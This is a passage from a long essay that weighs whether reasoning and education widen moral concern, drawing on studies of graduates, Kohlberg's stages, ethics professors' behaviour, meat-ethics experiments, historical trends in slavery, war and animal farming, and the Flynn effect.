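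Isen and colleagues argued that professors and courses probably mattered more than classmates, because the brightest students changed most and more intelligent people tend to resist peer pressure. Even if this is right, students could still have absorbed norms from their professors. They have at least as much reason to notice what their professors approve of as what their classmates do, since professors give the grades.

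Better evidence comes from places where the surrounding norms differ. Scott cites Drazanová, who compared many countries and found that education increased tolerance more where the liberal-democratic tradition was stronger. If students were mainly learning to reason, and reasoning led to tolerance, the strength of that tradition should matter less. He also cites an American study by Mendelberg and colleagues, in which students at colleges with many affluent students became more economically right-wing while they were there. Mendelberg and colleagues attributed this to the norms of the student body.

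According to TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology*, students showed no broad ideological change during their first year, but roommates moved towards each other's views. This could be conformity, but it could also come from arguing, since two people who concede each other's good points will end up closer together.

Graduates' political attitudes also vary with what they studied. In *Education and Political Attitudes*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2026) asked American and Dutch graduates how much their courses had emphasised 16 skills. They used the answers to score 80 fields by how much of that emphasis went to cultural and communicative skills, such as historical analysis and group discussion, rather than technical and economic skills. Graduates of the higher-scoring, more "human-centred" fields were more liberal on immigration, racial inequality,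 redistribution and foreign aid. These attitudes were linked to field of study about as strongly as to level of education, and sometimes more strongly.

Hooghe and colleagues used data from single surveys, so the link between field of study and views could arise because students with different views choose different fields. But they cite several studies from 2025 that followed students over time and found that the field itself changed their views. Engineers reason at least as hard as anthropologists, so if reasoning power itself widened moral concern, it would be surprising for the field to matter this much.

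The effect of education seems to depend on the subject studied, but this doesn't prove that students merely copy their teachers. Hooghe and colleagues think that human-centred courses teach students to explain people's lives by their circumstances, while technical and economic courses encourage them to point to individual choices. Like the voter who learned about lead paint, a student who learns why a poor district stays poor may become more willing to help without changing her final goals.

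*College and the “Culture War”* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) found that graduates in the humanities, arts and social sciences, and in science and engineering, shifted towards liberal morality in some way. But higher education also made people less relativist about morality, meaning less inclined to think that right and wrong depend on one's point of view. This result fits both readings, because students could become more confident in their conclusions either by finding good arguments or by spending four years among people who agreed with them.

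If education only taught graduates what to say, their new opinions should make little difference when acting on them would require a sacrifice. Wodtke considers one such theory, "ideological refinement", in *The Effects of Education on Beliefs about Racial Inequality*. It holds that education teaches members of a dominant group to protect their advantages by sounding unprejudiced. White Americans with more education are more likely to blame racial inequality on discrimination or poor schools, but several researchers have found them no more willing to support policies to reduce it.

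Wodtke compared 997 pairs of white siblings, and separately followed 1,076 white adults who were 18 to 34 when the study began. Ordinary comparisons suggested that education had sincerely changed people's beliefs about race, but his stricter comparisons suggested that unmeasured differences in background had inflated the effects and that the remaining changes might be superficial. One of his tests of sincerity was support for giving black applicants preference in hiring, which some people oppose because they think it unfair to use race at all. Support for a law against refusing to sell someone a house because of their race is a better test, since such a law requires only equal treatment.

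On the whole, norm absorption explains these findings better than reasoning alone does, especially the differences between countries and colleges. The two can also work together. A student may first take an opinion seriously because people she admires hold it, and then find that the arguments for it are good. But if norms determine how people's values change, able people should absorb bad norms as efficiently as good ones. Many perpetrators of Nazi crimes were highly educated, which is a worry for anyone who relies on education to improve values.

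### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

Most courses don't teach moral reasoning, so the effects of getting a degree are at best indirect evidence of what moral reasoning does. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral reasoning directly. Beginning in the 1950s, he told boys about a man called Heinz, whose wife was dying of cancer. A druggist was charging more than Heinz could raise for a drug that might save her, by a wide margin, and Heinz broke in and stole it. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done so. He was more interested in their reasons than their verdicts, and he sorted the reasons into six stages.

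| Stage | What the person appeals to | A reason someone might give about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment and obedience | He'll go to prison |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | He may need her help one day |
| 3 | The approval of people close to him | A good husband would do it |
| 4 | Law and social order | Society would collapse if everyone stole |
| 5 | The rights and purposes that laws serve | Her right to live outweighs the druggist's right to his property |
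| 6 | Principles acceptable from everyone's point of view | Even the druggist would agree if he might have been the wife |

Kohlberg claimed that people go through the stages in this order, and that each stage handles conflicts between people better than the one before. The sequence looks a lot like Singer's escalator, since concern begins with oneself, extends to one's group and society, and ends with everyone. Kohlberg, Anne Colby and colleagues (1983) followed 58 boys for 20 years and found that they almost always moved up one stage at a time and seldom slipped back. But few reached the fifth stage, and the researchers had already dropped the sixth from their scoring manual because they could not find people who clearly used it.

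Kohlberg's higher stages may also reflect a particular culture. John Snarey (1985) reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found the first four stages nearly everywhere. The fifth appeared in most urban and middle-class groups but was missing from the traditional village societies. This may be because city life and schooling help people reason better, or because Kohlberg treated the moral philosophy of educated liberals as the end point of human development, which would make his scale favor them.

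### The Defining Issues Test

Kohlberg's interviews took a long time to score, so his former collaborator James Rest developed a written alternative in the 1970s, the Defining Issues Test. It presents six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each with 12 considerations. The test-taker ranks the four most important considerations in each dilemma, and these receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the percentage of the 60 total points that goes to considerations from Kohlberg's two highest stages. If a test-taker's first choice in every dilemma came from those stages but none of their other choices did, those stages would receive 24 points, for a score of 40.

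Scores rise steeply with education. In Rest's 1979 figures, American junior high school students averaged about 22, senior high school students about 32, college students about 42, and doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science about 65. Rest and his colleagues estimated that education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in scores in samples with a wide range of schooling. This link is much stronger than any between intelligence and prejudice.

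Selection explains some of the link between education and moral judgment scores, but probably not all of it. Rest and Stephen Thoma (1985) followed 39 people for six years after high school. Scores kept rising among those who got more education and levelled off among the others. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985) reviewed 55 studies of moral education programmes and found that programmes built around discussing dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, while ordinary academic courses raised them by only about 0.1. Practice at arguing about moral questions therefore seems to improve performance on the test.

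It is less clear that a high score shows good moral judgement. The test asks people to recognise sophisticated considerations, which is easier for people who read well. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) argued that it measures little beyond verbal ability. In an experiment by Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983), conservative and moderate students got higher scores when they answered as they thought a political radical would. They evidently already understood the higher-scoring considerations but didn't consider them the most important. Defenders of the test can point to an earlier experiment by McGeorge (1975), in which students who tried to make a good impression scored no higher than usual. Still, the rise in scores with education may partly reflect familiarity with a political style of argument.

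Moral reasoning scores predict conduct to some extent. Augusto Blasi (1980) reviewed 75 studies that compared moral reasoning, on various measures, with behaviour such as honesty, helping and delinquency. In 57 of them, people with more advanced reasoning behaved better. Researchers who use Rest's test usually find correlations of around 0.3 at best. At 0.3, reasoning would account for about 9% of the variance in conduct, and of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score would behave better about 60% of the time. Even this may overstate the effect of reasoning. Young offenders get lower scores on average, but they have also had less schooling and more chaotic childhoods, either of which could affect both their scores and their behaviour.

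### Do ethics professors behave better?

Few people have had more practice at moral reasoning than professors of ethics. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years checking whether ethicists behave better than comparable academics. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about voting, giving blood, donating to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers, answering students' emails and eating meat. They also observed the behaviour directly where they could.

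The clearest contrast concerned meat.

| Professors | Considered it morally bad to eat mammals regularly | Ate a mammal at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other departments | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but the differences in what the three groups ate were small enough to be due to chance.

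Other measures gave similar results. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students, and ethicists answered 62% of them, other philosophers 59% and other professors 58%. Ethicists voted no more often than other professors. At philosophy conferences, they were about as likely as others to talk during presentations and let doors slam. Schwitzgebel (2009) found that obscure contemporary ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. Nobody knows who took them, so this is the weakest of his findings.

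Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better on most questions. The exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

These results are a serious problem for the view that expertise in moral reasoning improves conduct. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who decides that everyone ought to give up meat may conclude that she and her colleagues are behaving worse than she had thought, but keep eating meat because they do.

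The results are less of a problem for the general claim about education, because all the professors were highly educated and had learned to argue. The comparison shows only what specialising in ethics adds. Selection could also hide a benefit of studying ethics, for example if people who struggle to behave well are more likely to take it up. To measure the effect of moral arguments, researchers would have to assign people at random to study them.

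### A randomised ethics lesson

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, reports the dining-hall experiment that showed an argument could change conduct. The researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels in favour of vegetarianism, and the other read about giving to charity. Students in both groups discussed their topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could also watch a short video about it.

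In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the other group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, a drop of about one-seventh, and stayed at 52% in the other group. The researchers had also given out food vouchers to measure students' choices, but too few students used them to show an effect.

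Receipts avoid the main weakness of surveys, because students had no reason to choose a burrito to please a researcher. But it isn't obvious whether their behaviour changed because of the argument, the video, the discussion or the example of a vegetarian teaching assistant.

In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers tested the effect of the video. All 730 students in three classes read Rachels's article and discussed it, and half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. The proportion who considered factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% a few days after it, with no difference between those who had seen the video and those who hadn't. In receipts for 113 of the students, meat fell from 51% to 42% of purchases of $4.99 or more. Purchases did not change among 226 students who had not had the lesson. The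 fall may have been larger among students who saw the video, but the sample was too small to be sure. The researchers chose at random who saw the video, but not who got the lesson.

Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante randomly assigned some students at another Californian college to hear a 50-minute talk about the effects of meat on the climate and health. Those students bought less meat than the others, and still did three years later. But the talk appealed partly to self-interest, so they may not have become more concerned about anyone else.

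The Riverside experiments are the best evidence in this area that a moral argument can improve conduct, if eating less factory-farmed meat is an improvement. The changes were modest, and students could make them by choosing a different dish at the same counter. Many of the students presumably cared about animals already, so the article could appeal to an existing concern. They may also have learned mainly that philosophers disapprove of eating meat. Researchers could separate the force of the argument from the prestige of the people making it by having the same teachers assign an equally distinguished article in defence of eating meat.

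## Has moral concern widened over history?

Over the past three centuries, most societies have extended legal protection to people they used to exclude, and surveys since the mid-twentieth century show growing acceptance of minorities. The record on war is much less clear, and the harm people do to farmed animals has grown enormously. To the extent that moral concern has widened, premise 1 holds for whole societies as well as individuals, whatever caused the change.

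### Laws, punishments and attitudes

Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750. Vermont banned it for adults in 1777. An 1833 act freed about 800,000 people in Britain's colonies, and France ended colonial slavery for good in 1848. The United States had freed about 4 million people by the end of 1865, and Brazil abolished slavery in 1888. Mauritania became the last country to abolish it in 1981, and no recognised government now claims that one person may own another. Forced labour still exists, and the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in it on any given day in 2021.

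The starting date makes the progress in this series look steadier than it was. If the series began in 1086, it would show slavery falling, rising and falling again. About a tenth of the people recorded in the Domesday Book, England's survey of that year, were slaves. Slavery had almost disappeared from England by 1200, but in the eighteenth century British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country.

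Women's legal rights have a simpler history. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote. Switzerland did so nationally only in 1971. The philosopher Hanno Sauer points out in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that almost every country now grants all its adult citizens the vote, at least on paper. Other rights came later, and English courts did not recognise until 1991 that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife.

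Punishment has become less cruel in law. Prussia largely gave up judicial torture, which courts used to obtain confessions, in 1740. Austria followed in 1776 and France in the 1780s. Around 1800, English law prescribed death for more than 200 offences, and Britain hanged its last prisoners in 1964. But the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who disputes the idea of steady moral expansion in the essay *The Narrowing Circle*, argues that torture comes and goes. Parts of northern Europe used little of it before Roman rule, more under the Romans, little afterwards, then more again when centralising states revived Roman law. The eighteenth-century reforms may therefore be one downswing in a cycle. Amnesty International reported in 2014 that it had found torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over five years.

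The table shows some of the trends that have been measured. The criminologist Manuel Eisner compiled the homicide rates. The count of countries comes from Amnesty, the opinion polls from Gallup and the legal index from the World Bank. A score of 100 on the index would mean that women had the same rights as men in every area it covers.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides per 100,000 people a year, England | about 23 (13th and 14th centuries) | about 1 (20th century) |
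| Countries with no death penalty for any crime | 16 (1977) | 113 (2024) |
| Women's legal rights, world average out of 100 | 45.8 (1970) | 77.1 (2022) |
| Americans who approve of marriage between black and white people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) |
| Americans who support legal same-sex marriage | 27% (1996) | 69% (2024) |

Medieval homicide rates are rough because historians have to estimate local populations. Modern surgery also lowers the homicide rate by saving people who would once have died of their wounds. But England's rate had already fallen to about 1.5 per 100,000 people a year by the eighteenth century, when surgeons could do little for a stab wound, so medicine cannot explain most of the decline. Fear of execution might explain some of it, and that part would not show that people had come to care more about each other.

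Poll answers partly reflect what people think they ought to say, but it is still significant that the acceptable answer about interracial marriage has reversed within a lifetime. The trend extends beyond the United States and beyond the young. Sauer cites the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Each generation has been more liberal than the one before, and its members have stayed less traditional than their parents as they aged.

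### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker emphasized the "long peace", the period since 1945 in which large wars between states have been rare. Clauset tested whether this period is unusual in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and called a war large if at least 26,625 people died in battle. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

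Most of the apparent halving in the rate of large wars comes from the years 1914 to 1939, when ten began. Nine began in the 91 years before that, or one every ten years, which is similar to the rate since 1940.

War sizes also vary far more than most things people measure. Above about 7,000 deaths, they fit a power law, in which the probability of a war of size x is proportional to x^−α. Clauset estimated α at 1.53. The chance that a war reaches at least size x is then proportional to x^−0.53, so wars that kill at least 100,000 people are only about 3.4 times as common as wars that kill at least a million. He imagines Americans' heights following a power law with the same average as now. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass thousands of tiny ones before reaching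 a giant, and might conclude in the meantime that Americans were getting shorter.

Clauset tested how often chance alone produces a long peace by simulating histories in which the danger of a large war never changed. He kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as 1940 to 2003. He calculated that large wars would have to stay as rare as they have been since 1940 for about another 100 years before the pattern could be statistically distinguished from chance.

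Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Six or seven decades without one are therefore weak evidence of any change. In their abstract, they write that the results are "at variance" with the claim that violence has declined, but their analysis supports only the more modest conclusion, which they also state, that the data are evidence neither for nor against a change.

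The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a more negative verdict in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that he had looked at every way of defining a decline of war and found no long-term decline in any of them. According to the centre's *An End to War?*, he counted about two "systemic" wars, the kind that engulf the major powers, in each of the past five centuries. This amounts to a 2% chance each year. If that chance never changed, the probability of getting through the 80 years from 1945 to 2025 without such a war would be

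0.98^80 ≈ 0.20.

A peace this long has a one in five chance of occurring by luck, so it is unremarkable. It would have to last about 148 years, until 2093, before that chance fell below the customary 5%.

But a test that can't detect a decline doesn't show that there was none. If the yearly chance had halved to 1% in 1945, the probability of 80 quiet years would be about 45%. The peace is a little over twice as likely if the danger halved as if it stayed the same, which is mild evidence for Pinker's view. Clauset accepts that the danger may have changed and concludes only that the change cannot have been dramatic.

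In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, Pinker objected that his book had already spent 21 pages on historians who read too much into trends in war, and a dozen more on the enormous variation in war sizes. In 2012, he also wrote that the long peace might not last, and that an ageing Putin could end it by taking over one or two former Soviet republics. His critics therefore dispute the strength of his evidence more than any claim that peace is guaranteed. Earlier writers were less careful. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle, whom Cirillo quotes in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), wrote in 1858 that the steady decline of war must be evident to "the most hasty reader of European history".

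Part of the dispute is about how to measure war deaths. Pinker divides them by world population, which makes ancient wars look much worse. A common estimate is that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million of the world's roughly 240 million people. Scaled to the world population of 2015, that is equivalent to about 390 million deaths, while the Second World War is equivalent to about 230 million. But the An Lushan estimate depends on tax censuses, which may have missed survivors because the rebellion disrupted the census. Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be ten times smaller.

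Clauset objects that scaling by population treats every person on earth as equally likely to contribute to a war, which implies that more births in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. This is a good objection to using deaths per head to model how wars happen, but deaths per head is still the right measure of how much danger war poses to an ordinary person, and it can fall even if wars stay the same size. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found that wars have not become more severe despite strong population growth.

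Neither figure measures how willing people are to fight. National Geographic reported that Braumoeller tried to measure this by adjusting for states' opportunities to fight each other. In a passage from his book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he writes that, leaving aside the world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

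Newer statistical work has not settled the matter. *Pi-Change* (2026) looks for sudden shifts in combat deaths between 1816 and 2007, and its results favour the long peace. But the method assumes in advance that 1914 and 1939 are likely dates for a shift, so it is not a fully independent test. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines battle deaths with the frequency of words such as "anti-war" in books, an idea from Pinker. This works only if vocabulary and deaths changed at the same moment, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

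The economist Michael Spagat has noted that much of Pinker's book would still hold if his critics were right about war. But even a proven decline in war would be poor evidence of wider moral concern, because states can avoid war out of fear of nuclear retaliation without caring about each other's citizens.

### Beings that have lost standing

Gwern argues that defenders of the expanding circle count the groups added to it but not those dropped from it, such as gods and the dead. The ancient Greeks consulted their gods on matters of state and gave them land, treasure and food. Many societies also had lasting obligations to the dead, yet Europeans later ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and he provided for ten chaplains to do it. When Richard Dawkins described the arrangement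 in *The God Delusion*, the college still had Wykeham's endowment but said only two prayers a year for him.

One reply is that the moral circle can rightly lose members who don't exist or have no interests, because neglect can't harm them. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the essay, makes this reply about beings that people no longer think can be objects of concern. The reply works well for gods that people have stopped believing in. It is weaker for gods who still have believers, and Gwern argues that most modern believers give up far less for their gods than ancient ones did.

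If changed beliefs about facts excuse the loss of the gods, they should also reduce the credit for some of the gains. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in witches have become more knowledgeable but not more humane. A planter who frees his slaves on learning that they are as intelligent as he is may have the same values as before, like the voter who learned about lead paint.

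The dead are a harder case than the gods because they existed and, while alive, cared what would happen after their deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether breaking a promise to someone after he has died can harm him. If it can, modern people wrong the dead in a way that many of their ancestors would have found shocking.

Other losses involve beings who plainly exist. Sacred animals lost their religious protection. Prisoners are in some ways worse off than the reform of punishment suggests. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008, and a report that at least 50,000 men were in solitary confinement on any given day. A commenter on the Forum summary replies that prisoners were probably treated worse in the past. That seems likely for individual prisoners, but the share of Americans behind bars rose roughly fivefold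 between the early 1970s and 2008.

Legal protection of fetuses and newborns has both expanded and contracted over history. Rome's early laws required fathers to kill badly deformed newborns, and almost every state now treats that as murder. Many places have permitted abortion, then banned it, then permitted it again. Whether legal abortion narrows the circle of moral concern depends on whether a fetus belongs in it, and counting who is included cannot settle that.

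Sauer welcomes many contractions of the moral circle. Germany abolished the legal privileges of its nobility in 1919, and Italy stopped recognising noble titles when it became a republic in 1946. Both changes reduced the standing of a few people and improved life for everyone else. He is also sceptical of some expansions, such as New Zealand's 2017 decision to make the Whanganui River a legal person, though he respects its meaning for the local Māori. He thinks wider concern is only one kind of moral progress and often a by-product of other kinds. For instance, ending foot-binding in China brought nobody new into the circle, since parents who bound their daughters' feet already cared about them.

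Sauer also claims that people rarely withdraw moral status without good reason. He responds to the apparent counterexample of persecuted minorities by arguing that persecutors see their victims as vicious enemies, not as things that don't matter morally. Much propaganda does portray victims as enemies, but this response saves his claim only by changing what it means to be in the moral circle. People who killed their Tutsi neighbours in Rwanda in 1994 had stopped counting their victims' interests, whatever they thought of their victims' character.

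A comment under the Forum summary separates two questions that the word "circle" conflates: which beings people regard as possible objects of concern, and how much weight they give them. People rarely stop regarding a being as a possible object of concern, but the weight they give it constantly rises and falls because time and money spent on one group can't be spent on another. The case for a lasting expansion is much stronger for the first question than for the second.

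### Farmed animals

Moral concern has widened to include animals, but their treatment has become worse. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and most rich countries now have some protection for animals. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who think animals should have the same rights as people rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015. Meanwhile, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, the number of land animals slaughtered for food each year rose from about 8 billion in 1961 (fewer than three per person) to more than 80 billion (about ten per person). Many of them spend their lives in cages or crowded sheds.

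People's survey answers fit poorly with what they buy. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral circle, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, and 75% said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimates that about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, so most of those shoppers must be mistaken. Schwitzgebel and Rust found a similar gap among ethicists, who were far more likely to condemn eating meat than to avoid it.

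Sauer calls the treatment of animals an obvious case of moral regress and criticises optimists such as Pinker for neglecting it. He says animals' suffering could outweigh everything humans have gained, depending on how much animals matter. Singer's own standard counts the interests of any being that can feel, so this point is difficult to dismiss.

The Forum summary suggests that our ancestors would have built factory farms if they had known how, since they enjoyed watching dogs attack bears. That seems right, so factory farming does not show that people care less about animals than they used to. But in that case, a small gain in concern accompanied a huge gain in the power to do harm, and animals ended up much worse off.

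### Strangers and everyday kindness

The historical series are mostly about who has rights, but two other studies are about how people treat each other from day to day. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American studies of prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and similar experiments, which involved more than 63,000 participants between 1956 and 2017. Cooperation among strangers rose slightly over the period, even though the share of Americans who said in national surveys that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018.

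The rise in cooperation is small, and the participants were mostly students, a group whose makeup changed as universities admitted more kinds of people. Players can also gain from cooperating in many of these games, as they could in Proto's experiments, so the trend may not come from greater concern for others. It is still evidence against the belief that Americans have become more selfish.

The belief that people are becoming less moral is very common. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions about it from American surveys between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most respondents said that morality was declining, and surveys in dozens of other countries gave similar results. But when surveys asked about current behaviour, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over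 the decades, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance. Mastroianni and Gilbert think people believe in a decline because they hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present and forget the bad behaviour of the past.

Their result is also a problem for optimists, because ordinary decency didn't improve either. Americans became far more accepting of interracial marriage in these years but didn't report that people treated them any better. Extending moral concern to more people seems to be a different change from becoming kinder to those who already receive it.

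### Judging the past by present values

Any society that judges history by its own values might seem bound to find progress, because people's values will have become more like its own over time. A pious medieval villager would see moral collapse in modern Europe's empty churches and neglected graves.

Sauer's first reply is that people also judge past science by present standards, and nobody concludes from this that physics hasn't improved. But physics has checks that don't depend on what physicists believe, such as whether a bridge stays up, and it is hard to name an equivalent check for the claim that a chicken's suffering matters.

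His second reply is that modern values grew out of older ones. People who lived under the old rules found them inadequate, complained and changed them, and other societies copied the results. This is more persuasive, since it means that many reforms met standards people already held. But older values can also develop into worse ones. Many American slaveholders of Jefferson's generation called slavery a necessary evil. By 1837, after decades of argument, Senator John C. Calhoun was defending it as "a positive good".

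Another problem with the objection is that many people who hold today's values conclude that the treatment of farmed animals has become worse. They could not conclude this if those values guaranteed a favorable judgment of the present.

Circularity is a bigger problem for some trends than for others. Medieval English people already thought murder was wrong, so the fall in homicide is an improvement by their standards as well as ours. Enslaved people objected to slavery long before most free people did, and a slaveholder would have objected to being enslaved himself. Torture is a little harder, because learned judges defended it as a way to find the truth, though few of them would have wanted to undergo it. Acceptance of same-sex marriage is the most open to the objection, since many people in the past, and many today, would call it a decline. Its rise doesn't by itself show that the change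 is an improvement, so its defenders have to argue for it on its merits.

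## Did better reasoning cause the abolition of slavery and later reforms?

A reform can be an improvement even if reasoning had little to do with it. Reasoning did help end slavery in the British Empire, but people had argued against slavery for two centuries before Parliament acted. Their arguments succeeded only with help from religious movements, revolts, economic change and national pride. The twentieth-century rise in intelligence-test scores came too late to explain abolition and is probably too small to explain most of the change in attitudes since.

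### Which skills improved

The Flynn effect is the rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade over much of the twentieth century. It is named after James Flynn, a political philosopher who documented it in the 1980s. Few people had noticed it before because test publishers regularly reset the average to 100.

*Beyond the Flynn Effect* compares American children who took a standard intelligence test in 1947 and 1948 with children who took later versions, up to 2002. Overall scores rose by almost 18 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations, but some skills improved far more than others.

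| Part of the test | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Saying what two things have in common | 24 |
| Matching symbols at speed | 18 |
| Copying patterns with blocks | 16 |
| Vocabulary | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 2 |
| General information | 2 |

Children improved least on what schools teach directly and most on problems that nobody had taught them to solve. To say how dawn and dusk are alike, for example, a child has to think of several answers and choose the best one.

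Flynn thought it absurd to conclude that most of our ancestors were intellectually disabled, even though the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ between 50 and 70 by today's standards. He argued that their intelligence was "anchored in everyday reality", and that science later taught people to classify things abstractly and to reason about situations they had never met. In Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, the science writer Michael Shermer retells one of Flynn's favourite examples, from the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with illiterate Russian peasants. Luria asked them to suppose that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and then asked what colour bears are at the North Pole. They typically answered that they had only ever seen brown bears.

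Flynn suspected that the same change had affected moral thinking. In a 2013 talk, he recalled asking people of his father's generation how they would feel if they woke up black. They called it the dumbest thing he had ever said, since nobody had ever turned black overnight. But Flynn did not claim that the gains had made people wiser, and he considered wisdom a separate ability. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's review on Econlib, Flynn preferred to call people "more modern" rather than smarter.

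Caplan doubted that science could explain the gains, because American adults get only about 60% of basic true-or-false science questions right, and guessing would get 50%. A reader replied that people can become used to abstract thinking without remembering any science, and that earlier generations might have done even worse.

### A moral Flynn effect?

Pinker proposed a moral Flynn effect, in which better abstract reasoning improved people's values. He described many past attitudes as "moral stupidity". Big Think's *Blogging Better Angels* lists two of his examples: Theodore Roosevelt's remark that the only good Indians are dead ones, and Winston Churchill's fond memories of "jolly little wars against barbarous peoples". But both men wrote many books and were surely better at abstract thinking than most of their contemporaries.

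Pinker wrote only that the idea of a moral Flynn effect "is not crazy". Shermer is more confident, and compares grouping black and white people together as humans to grouping dogs and rabbits together as mammals. But slaveholders baptised the people they enslaved and tried them for crimes, so most knew that those people were human.

Shermer also cites the psychologist Heiner Rindermann, who found that countries with higher test scores in the 1960s and early 1970s had more democracy and a stronger rule of law in the 1990s, after controlling for earlier prosperity. The collapse of Soviet power may partly explain this result, since it let several well-schooled countries in eastern Europe become democratic at once. A large project in 2018 failed to replicate another of Shermer's examples, an experiment in which reading literary fiction made people better at judging others' emotions.

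A rough calculation suggests that any moral Flynn effect was modest. In Hodson and Busseri's British data, people one standard deviation higher in childhood intelligence were at most 0.29 standard deviations less racist as adults. If the same link held over time, the American gains would have reduced racism by

1.2 × 0.29 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

Americans' approval of interracial marriage has risen from 4% in 1958 to 94%, a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations if attitudes follow a bell curve. The rise in intelligence test scores would account for about a tenth of that shift. The true share could be higher, because people who change their minds first may persuade others, or lower, because the link between intelligence and racism may not be causal.

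### Before the rise and after the fall

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed its emancipation act in 1833. Psychologists had no intelligence tests until 1905, so nobody can say for certain how well people reasoned in 1807. Flynn and William Dickens suggested that IQ gains might have begun with the Industrial Revolution. The gains can't have continued at three points per decade since then, because that would put the average Briton's IQ in 1807 at about 42 by the standards of 2000. Shermer reports Flynn's estimate that even in 1900 only 3% of Americans had mentally demanding jobs.

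Abolition suggests that a major moral reform can happen without a large rise in IQ scores. This doesn't refute Pinker, who credited earlier reforms partly to the spread of books and applied the moral Flynn effect mainly to recent decades.

IQ scores have since fallen in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the generation born around 1975 and then declined. Younger brothers scored lower than older ones, so a change in which families had children cannot explain the decline. Conscripts' scores also fell in Denmark and Finland from the late 1990s. But social attitudes did not reverse. All three countries legalised same-sex marriage between 2009 and 2017, and surveys found growing acceptance of gay people.

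This is evidence against the idea that attitudes closely follow scores, but it is a weak test of a looser link between them. The falls in scores were small and affected only younger people. A Norwegian who died at 80 in 2010 had probably scored lower at 18 than young adults did in 2010, so the average adult's ability may have kept rising. People can also keep a conclusion after losing some of the skill that helped them reach it.

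### What the arguments contributed

People had argued against slavery long before a dozen men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787 to end the slave trade. The French jurist Jean Bodin attacked slavery in the 1570s. But as The Open University notes, most moral philosophers took slavery for granted until John Woolman and other Quakers organised a principled critique in the eighteenth century.

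Much of what the committee added was factual. Thomas Clarkson, its chief investigator, used interviews with sailors and ships' records to show that the trade killed so many British seamen that it could hardly be the naval training ground its defenders claimed. The committee also published a diagram of a slave ship with more than 400 people packed into its decks. Such evidence could change someone's mind without changing their final goals, as with the voter who learned about lead paint. The campaign's most famous image, a kneeling man in chains who asks "Am I not a man and a brother?", was instead an appeal to consistency.

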